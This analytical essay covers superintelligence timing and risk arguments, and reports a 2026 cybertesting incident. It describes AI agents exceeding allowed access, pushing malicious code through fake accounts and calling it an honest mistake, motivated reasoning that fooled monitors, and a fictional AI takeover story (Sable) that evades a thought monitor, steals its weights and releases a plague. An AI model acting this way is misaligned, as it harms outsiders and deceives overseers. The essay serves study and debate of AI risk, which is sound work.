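Concern for living people can also be a reason to build superintelligence. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes a person-affecting view, a surprising choice given his earlier paper "Astronomical Waste". He compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease who might die in surgery but will soon die without it. Yudkowsky and Soares warn that everyone dies if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom answers that everyone also dies if nobody builds it, mostly from ageing and disease.

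His simplest model compares launching superintelligence immediately with never launching it. Without it, people have about 40 years left on average, roughly the gap between global life expectancy and the median age. With it, he supposes, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country. About 0.07% of such people die each year, which gives a life expectancy of 1/0.0007, or around 1,400 years. If a launch has probability x of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy when

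(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40.

Dividing both sides by 1,400 gives 1 − x > 1/35, so x must be below 34/35, or about 97%.

Bostrom also considers a much smaller medical gain, from 40 years of life to 60. The launch then raises the average if (1 − x) × 60 > 40, so the risk x must be below one third. That threshold is still higher than many doomers' estimates, including Alexander's 20% for extinction. At a 10% risk, survivors would need to expect only 44.4 years of life instead of 40 for the launch to raise the average.

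### Choosing a launch date

In practice people could also launch the AI later. Waiting gives safety researchers more time, but people die in the meantime. Bostrom's next model assumes that in each year of waiting, the risk of catastrophe falls by a fixed fraction and about 2.5% of people die.

Suppose the risk starts at 50% and falls by a tenth each year. Waiting one year raises the chance of a successful launch from 50% to 55%, a gain that easily outweighs the deaths. Once the risk is down to 15%, another year adds only 1.5 percentage points. The 2.5% of people who die that year each lose an 85% chance of a very long life, which costs about 2.1 points, so it is better to launch. The break-even level of risk is

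(m₀ − m₁)/(m₀ + r),

where m₀ is the yearly death rate before launch (1/40), m₁ is the rate after it (1/1,400) and r is the continuous rate at which the risk declines (0.105 when it falls by a tenth each year). Here the formula gives 18.6%. A world that starts at 50% gets there in 9.4 years, and one that starts at 20% in eight months. Even at the best date, the launch has nearly a one in five chance of killing everyone.

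Very fast and very slow safety progress both favour an early launch. If the risk halves every year, it soon becomes low enough to launch. If it falls by only 1% a year, waiting achieves so little that launching is the better choice in the model at any risk below 69%.

Bostrom then adds three cumulative refinements. He discounts future years by 3% annually, assumes life after a successful launch is twice as good as life now, and gives each extra year of life less value than the one before.

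| Initial risk | Yearly fall in risk | Basic model | With discounting | Also with better life | Also with diminishing value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 10% | At once | At once | At once | At once |
| 20% | 10% | 8 months | 2.6 years | At once | 1.1 years |
| 50% | 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 8.4 years |
| 50% | 1% | At once | 29.1 years | At once | 4.4 years |
| 50% | None | At once | Never | At once | At once |
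| 95% | 50% | 4.8 years | 4.9 years | 4.2 years | 4.5 years |

Discounting matters because most of the promised benefit lies centuries away. At 3% a year, a life expectancy of 1,400 years is worth about 33 undiscounted years, and one of 40 years is worth about 18. The highest risk at which launching now is better than never launching therefore drops from 97% to 44%, so at a 50% risk with no safety progress, the best choice becomes never to launch. If life after launch is twice as good, the threshold rises to 72%.

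Diminishing value represents a familiar kind of caution. Few people would accept a coin flip that doubles their remaining years on heads and kills them on tails, even though their life expectancy would stay the same. Adding this caution lengthens most of the delays. Discounting usually has the larger effect when the risk falls by 10% a year or less, and caution has the larger effect when it falls by half or more a year.

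### Swift to harbor, slow to berth

A steady rate of safety progress is unrealistic, because researchers can learn much more from a finished system than from its weaker predecessors. Bostrom therefore distinguishes the years before superintelligence is technically possible from a deliberate pause between that point and full deployment. In his scenarios, the risk falls at a rate of 70% a year for the first few months of the pause and 25% a year for the next twelve months, after which progress slows sharply.

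Under these assumptions, the first 1.3 years of the pause remove nearly half of the remaining risk, while five years of earlier work, at 5% a year, would remove less than a quarter. With an initial risk of 20%, the best plan is to skip the five years if possible, reach the capability immediately and then pause for 1.3 years. Bostrom's slogan for this is "swift to harbor, slow to berth", which means developing the technology quickly, then slowing down before putting it fully to use. He also models safety tests, and finds that launching sooner when systems pass and later when they fail is better than fixing the date in advance.

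He warns that a badly managed pause could do more harm than good. Work might move to secret military projects, or computing power might pile up and make later progress more explosive. A temporary ban might also become permanent. He is more comfortable with a leading developer slowing down to take extra precautions while it is ahead, since that pause ends when a competitor catches up.

The best length for a pause depends on how much safer the extra time would make AI, which nobody has measured. Gan (2026) builds an economic model of AI regulation around this unknown in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*. His scenario uses judgments from the forecasting group behind "AI 2027", including a 75% chance of losing control of AI if development goes at full speed. In one plan, the developer does safety research first and reaches every later milestone no more than a year behind schedule. This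 lowers the risk to 8%, provided safety research is productive enough to achieve that in the time allowed. If these figures are even roughly right, people alive today should want the delay, because only about 2.5% of them would die while waiting. If safety research is much less productive, reaching the same level of safety could take years longer.

### Who would live to 1,400?

Bostrom's result depends on superintelligence extending ordinary people's lives. When readers of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on LessWrong, a rationalist forum, objected that its life expectancy figure of 1,400 years looked arbitrary, he agreed that he had picked it "somewhat arbitrarily" to show that life expectancy can rise even when the risk is high. He added that the paper's later models do not always recommend an immediate launch, even if people could live for a billion years.

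That reply covers how long people might live but not who would get the treatments. One reader asked what would happen if only 3,000 billionaires received them. Average life expectancy would then rise by less than five hours, and the highest acceptable risk would be around 1 in 80,000. This is an extreme case, but new medicines often reach poor countries late, and Bostrom assumes in his calculations that everyone benefits. He also treats death as the worst outcome, but another reader pointed out that a few people in control of a superintelligence could keep everyone else in permanent servitude.

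Medicine might also extend lives without superintelligence. Bostrom accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments would justify a much longer wait, and he models a world with them, but he does not estimate how likely they are. In his replies he said that progress had been slow so far and AI short of superintelligence might speed it up.

Even if the benefits were equal, the best launch date would differ from person to person. If the risk falls by a tenth each year, the break-even formula implies that someone with ten years left to live should accept a launch at a 48% risk of death, while someone with seventy years left should wait until the risk falls to 11%. Bostrom thinks giving extra weight to the worst off would favour an earlier launch, because people who are old, sick or poor have less to lose and less time to wait. But a policy that suits them would expose children to a risk that is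 foolish to take from the children's point of view.

### Consent and the wish for a future

Whoever launches a superintelligence chooses for everyone, unlike a heart patient deciding whether to have surgery. The Swedish mathematician Olle Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, complains that Bostrom never mentions consent, and argues that a launch should need the agreement of a solid majority of the world's population. He doubts that ordinary people would accept even a 1% risk of an AI apocalypse in return for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey to support this. Responding to a similar complaint on LessWrong, Bostrom said that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the options. That is a fair defence of doing the calculation, but it does not entitle anyone to act on the result.

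Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that people also want their children to be happy and the world to continue, which a count of life-years leaves out. Bostrom agreed, but noted that concern for children favours a later launch while concern for elderly parents favours an earlier one, so the two may roughly cancel. He accepted that the wish for the world not to end needs a separate analysis, which he had put off and might never write.

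That omission greatly affects the results. A LessWrong reader reran the basic model assuming that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for future generations. With an initial risk of 20%, falling by a tenth each year, the launch moved from eight months away to eleven years away. Life expectancy fell from another 1,120 years to 1,008, and the risk at launch fell from about 19% to 6%. A modest wish for future generations to exist was enough to produce this delay, without longtermist calculations.

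The same reader found an uncomfortable implication in a footnote, where Bostrom says that p(doom) could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. On that reading, the simple model would also justify killing roughly 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. Bostrom replied that the model shows only when life expectancy rises, not what is acceptable, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from letting a technology develop. He is right about what the model shows, but the example is still a good reason not to treat average life expectancy as a complete guide to policy.

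Haggstrom fears that policymakers will do just that. He calls the paper's restriction to existing people a "deniability clause" that lets Bostrom disown a reckless recommendation after making it. Bostrom had stated the restriction in his subtitle and abstract, and he wrote that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. Marginal Revolution's *Optimal timing for superintelligence* (2026), an early notice of the paper on an economics blog, quoted the abstract with the restriction included. But some of the paper's most memorable lines lack this qualification, including the claim that surgery is the right analogy. Bostrom conceded that people might well quote the paper carelessly.

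He also told his LessWrong critics that he would not argue that the person-affecting view is correct. He regards it as part of a "moral parliament", in which several ethical theories each carry some weight. A well-known problem for the view concerns a couple who can either have a child now whose life will be barely worth living, or wait and have a different child with a wonderful life. Strict person-affecting views permit having the first child, because that child is not worse off for being born. Philosophers long considered this the most serious objection to such views, but *A Non-Identity Dilemma for Person-Affecting Views* notes that a growing number now accept the conclusion, while others have developed broader versions of the view that avoid it.

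### The same risk, opposite policies

People who agree on p(doom) can still disagree about what to do. Suppose a launch today has a 20% chance of killing everyone, and safety research lowers that risk by 1% of its value each year. Waiting a year then cuts the risk by 0.2 percentage points. But 2.5% of the people alive now die during that year, and each of them loses an 80% chance of a very long life. Averaged over everyone alive now, that loss is about two percentage points, ten times the gain, so people alive now should want to launch at once.

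A longtermist who expects humanity to last a billion years should want to wait. By the reasoning of "Astronomical Waste", cutting existential risk by 0.2 percentage points would justify a delay of up to two million years. Other existential risks would continue during the delay, but Ord's estimates imply that they add less than 0.1 percentage points a year. The conflict depends on the future being vast. In Thorstad's simplest model, with a 20% risk in every century, the same cut would justify a delay of only about one year.

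When the risk is very high, the two moral views often lead to the same conclusion. Someone who puts the risk at 95% and expects it to halve every year should wait nearly five years, even if only people alive today count. If the risk is 99% with no prospect of progress, the best choice in Bostrom's model is never to launch. Yudkowsky and Soares expect something close to that level of risk from present methods. The choice of moral view matters most to people who think the danger is serious but far from certain and who expect safety research to be slow.

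## The argument that superhuman AI would kill everyone

Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* to explain to ordinary readers why they think superintelligence would cause human extinction. Their institute avoids putting a number on the risk, but Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Book Review*, guesses that its staff put it at around 95% to 99%. Kraus (2025) reports in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, a review for the national security site Lawfare, that Yudkowsky once told a New York Times columnist that he had a 99.5% chance of being killed by AI.

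The prediction is conditional. Yudkowsky and Soares don't say when superintelligence will arrive, and no existing system worries them. They claim that if anyone builds an AI "smarter than humanity collectively" with anything like today's methods, everyone on Earth will die. Their argument has five premises:

1. Developers grow AI systems through training, so nobody chooses the goals those systems end up with.
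2. Those goals will differ from what people want.
3. Almost any goal gives a capable system reasons to gather resources and to stop people from switching it off.
4. A superintelligence would win a conflict with humanity.
5. There is no second try, because the first failure kills everyone.

The conclusion depends on all five premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true, assuming the earlier ones are, the chance that all five are true is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. Reaching 95% requires 99% for each premise. Critics can therefore cast doubt on the book's confident conclusion without refuting any single premise, though even 60% for each leaves an 8% chance of extinction.

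### Goals that nobody wrote

Engineers make a large language model by arranging billions of numbers in a repetitive mathematical structure. An optimisation algorithm then adjusts the numbers over several months as it processes trillions of words. The final numbers, called weights, determine how the model behaves, but nobody can predict its behaviour by looking at 500 billion of them. Yudkowsky and Soares say such systems are "grown, not crafted", and compare the engineers to parents, who know how to make a baby but have little idea how its DNA will shape its behaviour.

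They use the word "goal" for any outcome a system persistently steers towards, whether or not it feels anything. They describe the chess program Stockfish as "wanting" to win because it defends its pieces, lays traps and wins. Training strengthens whatever behaviour leads to success, which they argue includes this kind of steering. Companies also have a reason to encourage it, since customers will pay for AI agents that can pursue an objective on their own.

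In *More Was Possible*, a review for Asterisk, Collier doubts that it matters whether an AI is grown or written by hand. Collier, a rationalist who worries about superintelligence herself, points out that Yudkowsky had already reached the same conclusion in 2006, when he assumed that programmers would write an AI's code by hand. He argued then that an AI's values would change abruptly as it improved itself. If that is the real danger, the way engineers build today's models doesn't matter to the argument.

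Collier adds that modern training may even count against the argument. Language models learn from human writing, which is full of human values, and the harm they have done so far has had familiar causes. For example, chatbots flatter people into dependency because flattery keeps them engaged, which makes money. Yudkowsky and Soares cite "Sydney", a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot that flew into a jealous rage after failing to break up a journalist's marriage. Collier replies that jealousy is a familiar human emotion and that developers have mostly fixed the problem. When she wrote in September 2025, ChatGPT had 700 million weekly users, and such open hostility was extremely rare.

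Yudkowsky and Soares could answer that methods which work on a small model from 2023 may fail on a far more capable one. Collier agrees, but she objects that they use current systems as evidence when the systems behave badly and dismiss them when they behave well. That is a fair criticism of the book, but the weights are still hard to interpret, and good behaviour in ordinary use is weak evidence about situations that nobody has tested.

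### From ice cream to Mink

Yudkowsky and Soares base their second premise on human evolution. Natural selection favours organisms that survive and reproduce, yet it produced people who crave ice cream and Doritos. Alexander's review adds that people also take vows of celibacy, use contraception and devote their lives to quantum gravity. Someone who knew only the rule "leave many descendants" could not have predicted any of this. In the same way, developers may train an AI to obey commands or score well on tests and end up with one that pursues something only loosely related to either.

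The book illustrates this with a hypothetical chatbot named Mink, which a company trains to keep users engaged. In the simplest version, a superintelligent Mink cages people and forces them to chat and express delight all day. In a slightly more complicated version, it prefers artificial chat partners, so it kills everyone and talks to AIs it has built. In a third, nonsense such as "SoLiDgOldMaGiKaRp" activates its engagement detector more strongly than any conversation, much as opioids affect the human brain, so Mink spends eternity receiving nonsense. In the last, it comes to prefer angry partners for reasons no one could have foreseen.

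Kraus objects that nobody supervised evolution, whereas AI engineers can pause training, try clever tests and change what they don't like. Their employers also have to sell useful products and obey laws such as the European Union's AI Act. MacAskill, in his review of the book, complains that Yudkowsky and Soares treat imperfect alignment as if it were catastrophic misalignment. An AI could care about a few odd things, or care about people somewhat less than its makers hoped, without wanting anyone dead.

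Yudkowsky and Soares use the example of the artificial chat partners to argue that a near miss could be fatal. In that version, Mink's goal is very close to the one its makers intended, but achieving it no longer requires human beings. They also doubt that tests would reveal the problem. While Mink is weak, it will say that it wants good conversations with people, because that answer keeps the company happy. Even a perfect lie detector might find nothing, because Mink could be sincere, just as a person who has never heard of heroin can sincerely say she doesn't want any.

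Mink is dangerous because it has a single goal and pursues it without limit. An AI with many half-formed aims, including some reluctance to kill, might serve people badly without killing them all. Evolution is an ambiguous precedent, since most people make little effort to spread their genes but still love their children. The analogy makes some mismatch between training and goals look likely, but it is much weaker evidence of how bad the mismatch would be.

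### Why a chess program protects its queen

Any good chess program protects its queen, because a player who loses the queen usually loses the game. Philosophers call keeping the queen an instrumental goal, one pursued only as a means to another. Money, electricity and computing power would be useful in the same way to an AI acting in the world. So would staying switched on, since a system can't finish a task after someone turns it off. The AI would also have a reason to resist changes to its goals, because the altered system would work towards something else.

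AI safety researchers use the term "instrumental convergence" for this tendency of very different final goals to lead to the same intermediate ones. A related idea, the orthogonality thesis, holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, so an AI would not automatically become kinder as it became more intelligent. On this view, an AI could cause human extinction without malice because, in a well-known line that Collier quotes, "you are made out of atoms which it can use for something else".

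Yudkowsky and Soares consider whether an AI might spare us because we were useful as workers, trading partners or pets, or because it didn't care enough to kill us. They answer that a world of flourishing people would almost never be the most efficient way to serve an AI's strange purpose. They think an AI would be as unlikely to create such a world by accident as we would be to build all our houses with a prime number of stones. Collier finds some of these replies convincing, though she notes that people were already making them in 2008.

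Pinker has mocked doomers for "imagining that an intelligent tool will develop an alpha-male lust for domination". Readers on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, replied in *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker debate AI scaling* that he had overlooked instrumental convergence. They were right, because doomers don't assume any such lust. They argue that an AI would seek power because power would help it achieve its goals, just as the chess program Stockfish protects its queen because doing so helps it win.

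But Stockfish also shows the limits of the argument. It does nothing to stop a person from closing the program, even though that ends any chance of winning, because it plans only moves on the chessboard. An AI would have strong reasons to seek power only if it planned about the wider world, over long periods, for a goal that more resources could always advance. A system with a small task and a deadline has little use for vast resources. Whether companies will build such a power-seeking AI is an empirical question, and the signs favour Yudkowsky and Soares. Collier wrote in 2025 that AI systems still struggled to carry out long-term plans but that every major lab was trying to build ones that could. AI systems have since become much better at long tasks.

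### A cavalry regiment from 1825

Yudkowsky and Soares compare humanity at war with a superintelligence to a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern army. The cavalry would lose to weapons it could not have imagined. A superintelligence might also think thousands of times faster than people, because the switches in computer chips are much faster than neurons, and it could copy itself in minutes.

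Three chapters tell the story of Sable, an AI that takes over the world. Its developer runs it on all the company's chips at once to solve difficult mathematics, while a smaller AI watches for forbidden thoughts. Sable starts thinking in a way the monitor can't follow, and makes sure its plans carry over to a weaker version that the company sells to the public. Copies of that version steal Sable's weights, hack cryptocurrency to rent computers, and recruit people who believe Sable is their boyfriend.

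Sable at first needs people to maintain the data centres, so it doesn't kill everyone immediately. Instead it releases what seems to be a mild cold, and a month later the infected develop an average of twelve kinds of cancer. Desperate for cures, humanity gives Sable vast computing power and lets AI do the work of the sick. Once Sable has enough factories and robots to manage alone, it no longer needs people. They may die simply because its waste heat boils the oceans.

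Kraus replies that intelligence is not the same as power, and that people could stop Sable at every obstacle it overcomes. Researchers could halt a model that starts thinking in a language they can't read. Companies could guard their weights better, laboratories could tighten their security, and cheap language models could read everything a more powerful AI writes. Scientific experiments also take time, and by then there might be billions of other capable AIs with their own reasons to prevent a takeover.

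Yudkowsky and Soares expect a superintelligence to learn far more from existing data than people do, run advanced simulations and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. They also think other AIs might collude with it against humans, because nobody would know how to align them either. But that would require alignment to fail almost everywhere. If developers could make most AIs even moderately loyal, humanity would have powerful allies.

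Kraus also finds the world around Sable implausible. Sable can solve the Riemann hypothesis, a famously difficult problem in mathematics, as soon as its training ends. Yet its developer does no real safety testing, governments have no meaningful AI laws, and nobody suspects AI of causing the plague. Kraus thinks these assumptions were already unrealistic in 2025 and would be even less plausible once AI could do what Sable does.

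Alexander has the opposite complaint in Astral Codex Ten, that the story makes the takeover look too difficult. In 2005 people doubted that anyone would be foolish enough to connect a dangerous AI to the internet, so Yudkowsky's circle worked out ingenious ways for it to escape. Alexander now thinks the only reasonable response to that doubt is "lol". He prefers the "AI 2027" scenario, in which people gradually hand the economy to AI because it is profitable. His version weakens Kraus's defences, which are little use if people give AI control willingly, but it also gives people years to notice that something is wrong.

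### One shot

Engineers usually learn from failure, but Yudkowsky and Soares write that "humanity only gets one shot at the real test". They compare aligning a superintelligence to three kinds of engineering that leave little room for error. Faults in a space probe often appear only after launch, when nobody can reach it. A nuclear reactor can run out of control faster than its operators can react. Computer security has to withstand an intelligent attacker searching for any weakness, and with a superintelligence, the attacker could be the system that engineers are trying to control.

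Collier argues that this depends on a fast takeoff, a rapid jump from AI that is worse than people at most intellectual tasks to AI that is far better. If AI improves in smaller steps, researchers can learn from many systems too weak to kill everyone. To her surprise, the book gives fast takeoff only two sentences, in its introduction. Yudkowsky once predicted that AI would spend almost no time between the levels of a village idiot and Einstein, but it has spent years there.

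Reviewers who disagree about much else, including MacAskill and Alexander, objected to the reliance on sudden jumps in capability. Alexander complained that Sable becomes dangerous through a "parallel scaling technique" that makes it much smarter when it runs on more chips. He says Yudkowsky and Soares should defend this idea if they think such a technique is likely, because it is their main disagreement with more moderate doomers. He has argued with them about sudden jumps before and still doesn't understand why they expect one.

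In his response to Collier, Yudkowsky said that his argument doesn't depend on a fast takeoff. He has a point, because even gradual progress eventually produces a first system capable of killing everyone, and all earlier tests will have been on systems that weren't capable of it. He and Soares compare relying on those tests to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it worked on Earth. But tests on Earth help engineers build spacecraft that reach Mars, and tests on AI would be more useful if the gap between the last safe system and the first dangerous one were smaller. Nobody has measured that gap. Having only one attempt makes failure disastrous but doesn't show that failure is likely.

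Kraus suggests that the best reason for optimism may be that AI could help with alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that finding a problem is easier than fixing it, that an AI clever enough to solve alignment would be too dangerous to trust, and that people can't tell good solutions from bad ones. The last claim seems too strong. Researchers may not be able to confirm that a method will work on a superintelligence, but they can check whether an AI has helped them build a better monitor or a harder test for the next model.

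### The ban

Yudkowsky and Soares want an international treaty to stop all research that could lead to superintelligence. Inspectors would monitor most of the world's advanced AI chips. It would be illegal to own more than eight of the most powerful chips available in 2024 without monitoring. Companies train their leading models on tens of thousands. The treaty would also ban research into more efficient training, because it might let people build dangerous systems with very few chips.

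Countries that signed would enforce the ban against those that refused, with military strikes on data centres as a last resort. They would have to strike even if the other country threatened nuclear war. The ban would last for decades, and the book tentatively suggests using the time to enhance human intelligence, so that cleverer people could work on alignment.

Alexander considers the proposed treaty reasonable if the premises are true, and says it mostly follows the usual methods of nuclear arms control. He is more interested in how to persuade the major powers to sign it, which the book covers only briefly. Collier reports that mainstream AI safety groups think the ban can't be implemented and that trying would wreck the world economy. She also argues that the case for the ban depends on the more doubtful parts of the theory. If progress is gradual and AIs can help monitor one another,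 slower and more careful development might be safer than a treaty that some countries would secretly break.

### Catastrophes that would change everything

Alexander recommends the book to the general public, although he put his own p(doom) below 25% when he reviewed it in 2025. He thinks many people conclude that its argument must be false because it isn't obviously true and accepting it would mean changing everything, which would be inconvenient, though they rarely give this as their reason.

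He admits that he treats other alarming predictions the same way, including the claim that falling sperm counts will soon make natural conception impossible. Ignoring such warnings is often wise. Fear of overpopulation led governments to forcibly sterilise millions of people, and a stronger response would have done much more harm. But ignoring warnings also left countries unprepared for COVID-19. The media dismissed warnings of a pandemic as speculative while the virus was still confined to China.

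He thinks deciding which warnings to take seriously requires practical wisdom, and he offers no rule for it. But he argues that AI deserves more concern than sperm counts, partly because people would have little chance to react after a superintelligence had turned against them. That reason depends on some of the disputed premises. Someone who expects years of visible trouble first could sensibly wait for more evidence.

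### Pinker and Alexander exchange letters

When Alexander challenged Pinker to a debate on 20 September 2026, he complained that Pinker had called people like him "paranoid and preposterous". Pinker (2026) declined in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*, saying that debates reward clever put-downs and reduce complicated questions to two sides. He apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's integrity, but still called most doomer scenarios preposterous, beginning with the paperclip maximiser, an imaginary AI that uses our bodies as raw material for paperclips.

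Pinker's first argument was that intelligence should not be treated as a single quantity. In his October reply, Alexander listed Pinker's earlier doubts about OpenAI's GPT models, which began with GPT-2 in 2019. In 2022, Gary Marcus had pointed out that the models of the time could not work out how many trophies were on a table after someone put down two and added another. Alexander predicted that larger models would overcome such failures and Pinker guessed that they wouldn't, but GPT-4 could do the sum easily.

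Alexander also defended the idea of general intelligence. People who do well on one kind of mental test tend to do well on others, and researchers have found similar patterns in rats, primates and birds. Likewise, the AI models that translate best tend to write the best sonnets and political forecasts, often without specific training in those skills. He accepted that progress would eventually level off, but saw no reason to expect this just below the human level.

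Brock (2026), in *Intelligence Is Not a Quantity*, takes a view close to Pinker's. He notes that researchers once collected about seventy definitions of intelligence, no two of which quite agreed, and he says nobody has justified the assumption that intelligence is a quantity. But Alexander's argument does not depend on a unit of intelligence or a machine that knows everything. Pinker's objection is stronger against the book's comparison with the 1825 cavalry, which assumes that better thinking would quickly produce overwhelming weapons.

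The dispute also covered AI's dependence on people. In *Ayn Rand Scores the Alexander-Pinker Brawl* (Robbins, 2026), a satire that awards points to each side, Pinker treats AI's need for human-made chips and electricity as protection against an apocalypse, while Alexander expects people to hand over control. Yudkowsky and Soares also accept that AI would depend on people at first, which is why Sable waits until it has robots. The protection would last only until machines could run power stations and chip factories by themselves, and neither Pinker nor Alexander can know how long that would take.

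In his November rejoinder, Pinker noted that Alexander had put the chance of AI extinguishing humanity at one in five in one essay and one in three in another, which made it more likely than Marco Rubio winning the 2028 Republican presidential nomination. According to Robbins, Pinker dismissed such estimates as "moods with decimal points". He had earlier accused doomers of "throwing in one dubious assumption after another", in a passage that appeared in Marginal Revolution's *Steven Pinker on existential risk* (2023).

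He is right that nobody has measured these probabilities, but a long chain of doubtful premises doesn't make the conclusion absurd. Giving each of the five premises only a 40% chance still makes the conclusion about 1% likely if somebody builds superintelligence. A danger of that size may not justify a worldwide ban, but calling it preposterous requires much greater confidence that at least one premise is false.

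In *AI Doomsday Predictions Don't Add Up* (Shermer, 2026), a podcast episode from later that week, Pinker also questions whether greater intelligence brings a desire for power. Pinker and Alexander seem closer on policy than their language suggests. As Robbins reads them, both think AI is dangerous and favour regulation, and neither wants a ban now. Alexander would, however, support a permanent ban on minds smarter than ours if alignment research fell short.

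### Which premises survive

| Premise | Kind of claim | What the critics mostly accept | What they dispute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody chooses an AI's goals | Empirical | Engineers can't read a model's goals from its weights | That the goals will be alien |
| The goals will differ from ours | Empirical | Training can go wrong in surprising ways | That the difference will be catastrophic |
| Most goals favour gaining resources and resisting shutdown | Partly conceptual | Resources and survival are useful for many goals | That AIs will pursue goals without limit |
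| A superintelligence would win | Partly true by definition | An AI that could outplan all of humanity would be very dangerous | That it could overcome every defence |
| There is no second try | Partly conceptual | Nobody recovers from extinction | That weaker systems can't teach us enough |

The conceptual parts of the argument are the hardest to dispute, but they establish less than the book's title claims. If Yudkowsky and Soares define superintelligence as something that can outwit all of humanity, it would probably win a conflict with us. But we can't infer from this definition whether such a system would appear suddenly or only after years of work on monitoring and defence. Survival also helps with most goals, but we still need evidence about which goals training produces and how single-mindedly AIs pursue them.

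Collier says AI safety advocates still widely agree that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but are more divided on whether this would lead to extinction. The critics who know the argument best therefore accept much of the danger. They reject the near-certainty of extinction, mainly because the book doesn't show that alignment will fail catastrophically or that work on weaker systems will be useless.

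## What the behaviour of today's AI systems shows

Yudkowsky and Soares think training gives AI systems goals nobody chose. Their critics think work on weaker systems will reveal such problems in time to fix them. An incident in July 2026 is relevant to both claims, and both sides cite it.

### The July 2026 incident

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI, was measuring how well seven models could break into simulated computer networks and retrieve protected data. According to its *Incident Report*, agents in ten of the 122 runs went beyond the simulation and took 19 unauthorised actions on the live internet, aimed at real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two.

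In the worst run, Mythos 5 tried the permitted methods first and failed. It then picked a public software project whose developer had nothing to do with the test, submitted a malicious change to the code, and used fake identities to press for its approval. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that an outside developer examined the code and warned that it was malicious. The model called the problem an honest mistake, made it look as though it had fixed the code, and tried to add the malicious code again. Nobody approved the change. One agent also posted public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts it had left behind.

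UK AISI found no resulting harm. Its security team noticed suspicious traffic and stopped all the runs within an hour. But the institute said that in several cases the difference between failure and success was small and depended on human vigilance instead of a technical barrier.

The test conditions were unusual. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off the filters that normally block cyberattacks, so Mythos 5 did not escape containment. Nobody had told the agents to leave outsiders alone. Some instructions also mistakenly prohibited use of the network needed for the intended solution, and Mythos 5 tried to attack the forbidden route in seven of the ten runs where it had these instructions. The faulty instructions don't fully explain the behaviour, because agents also misbehaved in some runs that they could have solved as intended. Anthropic's *An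 alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) counts nine of the 43 Mythos 5 runs, about one in five, in which the model's unsanctioned actions affected real people and organisations.

### Telling the model that its target was real

Mythos 5 may have thought the developer was part of the exercise. In its written reasoning, it called the people it was targeting "personas". In October, UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reported the results of a study of why the model acted as it did.

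In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the attack. During long tasks, a model periodically summarises its progress and continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and made up to 16 edits stating or suggesting that the developer was a real person with no part in the test. They then let Mythos 5 continue in a simulation with no internet access. Separately, they gave it the same summary and asked it questions about the situation.

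After about four edits, Mythos 5 usually answered that an attack would harm a real person and was out of scope. But when it resumed the task, it continued to attack or prepare to attack, including in all 25 runs with the full 16 edits. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" stopped it in 22 of 25 runs.

The model's reasons for thinking the developer was simulated were often poor. It pointed to a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant, although many human programmers keep one. In some answers it treated the year, 2026, as a sign of a simulation, although that was the actual year. Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of invalid argument, all favouring the conclusion that the developer wasn't real. They call this "motivated reasoning" and suspect that training rewarded the model for reaching whatever conclusion let it finish its task. Their evidence for this is indirect, because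 they didn't have the details of Anthropic's training process.

Reasoning of this kind also makes a model harder to supervise, because the automated monitors that companies use to read their models' output may accept a false excuse. Järviniemi and colleagues say Anthropic's monitor would probably have missed an earlier incident for this reason. Anthropic reports that in its own incidents, testers had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected it to the real internet. In one of these tests, Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software library.

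The replays weaken the common optimistic argument that a sufficiently intelligent system would understand what people want and therefore do it. Mythos 5 could usually identify what was wrong with the attack, but its answer had little effect on what it did next.

### Better behaviour or better test-taking?

Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges to see whether the problem was confined to one model. The table shows the share of runs in which each model tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider, and the main reason found in its written reasoning when it did not.

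| Model | Developer | Attempted delivery | Main reason for not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | Anthropic | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| Mythos 5 | Anthropic | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| Opus 5 | Anthropic | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 | Anthropic | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 | OpenAI | 0% | Practical obstacles |
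| GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |

Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5. According to XenoSpectrum, the company suggests that better alignment training may have contributed, but UK AISI can't rule out that the newer models were cautious because they recognised they were being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of an alignment test in only 2% of its runs, and later Anthropic models did so much more often. Both explanations could be partly true.

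UK AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) reported that OpenAI's models had become more prone to such attacks, based on tests the institute ran before Astra's public release. Astra's result is hard to interpret because the model stated in 89% of its runs that its tool results were fabricated. It might act differently on the real internet, though the attacks still broke the rules of the task. GPT-5.5's perfect score is only partly reassuring, since a model that stops mainly because of practical obstacles might attack when there are fewer of them.

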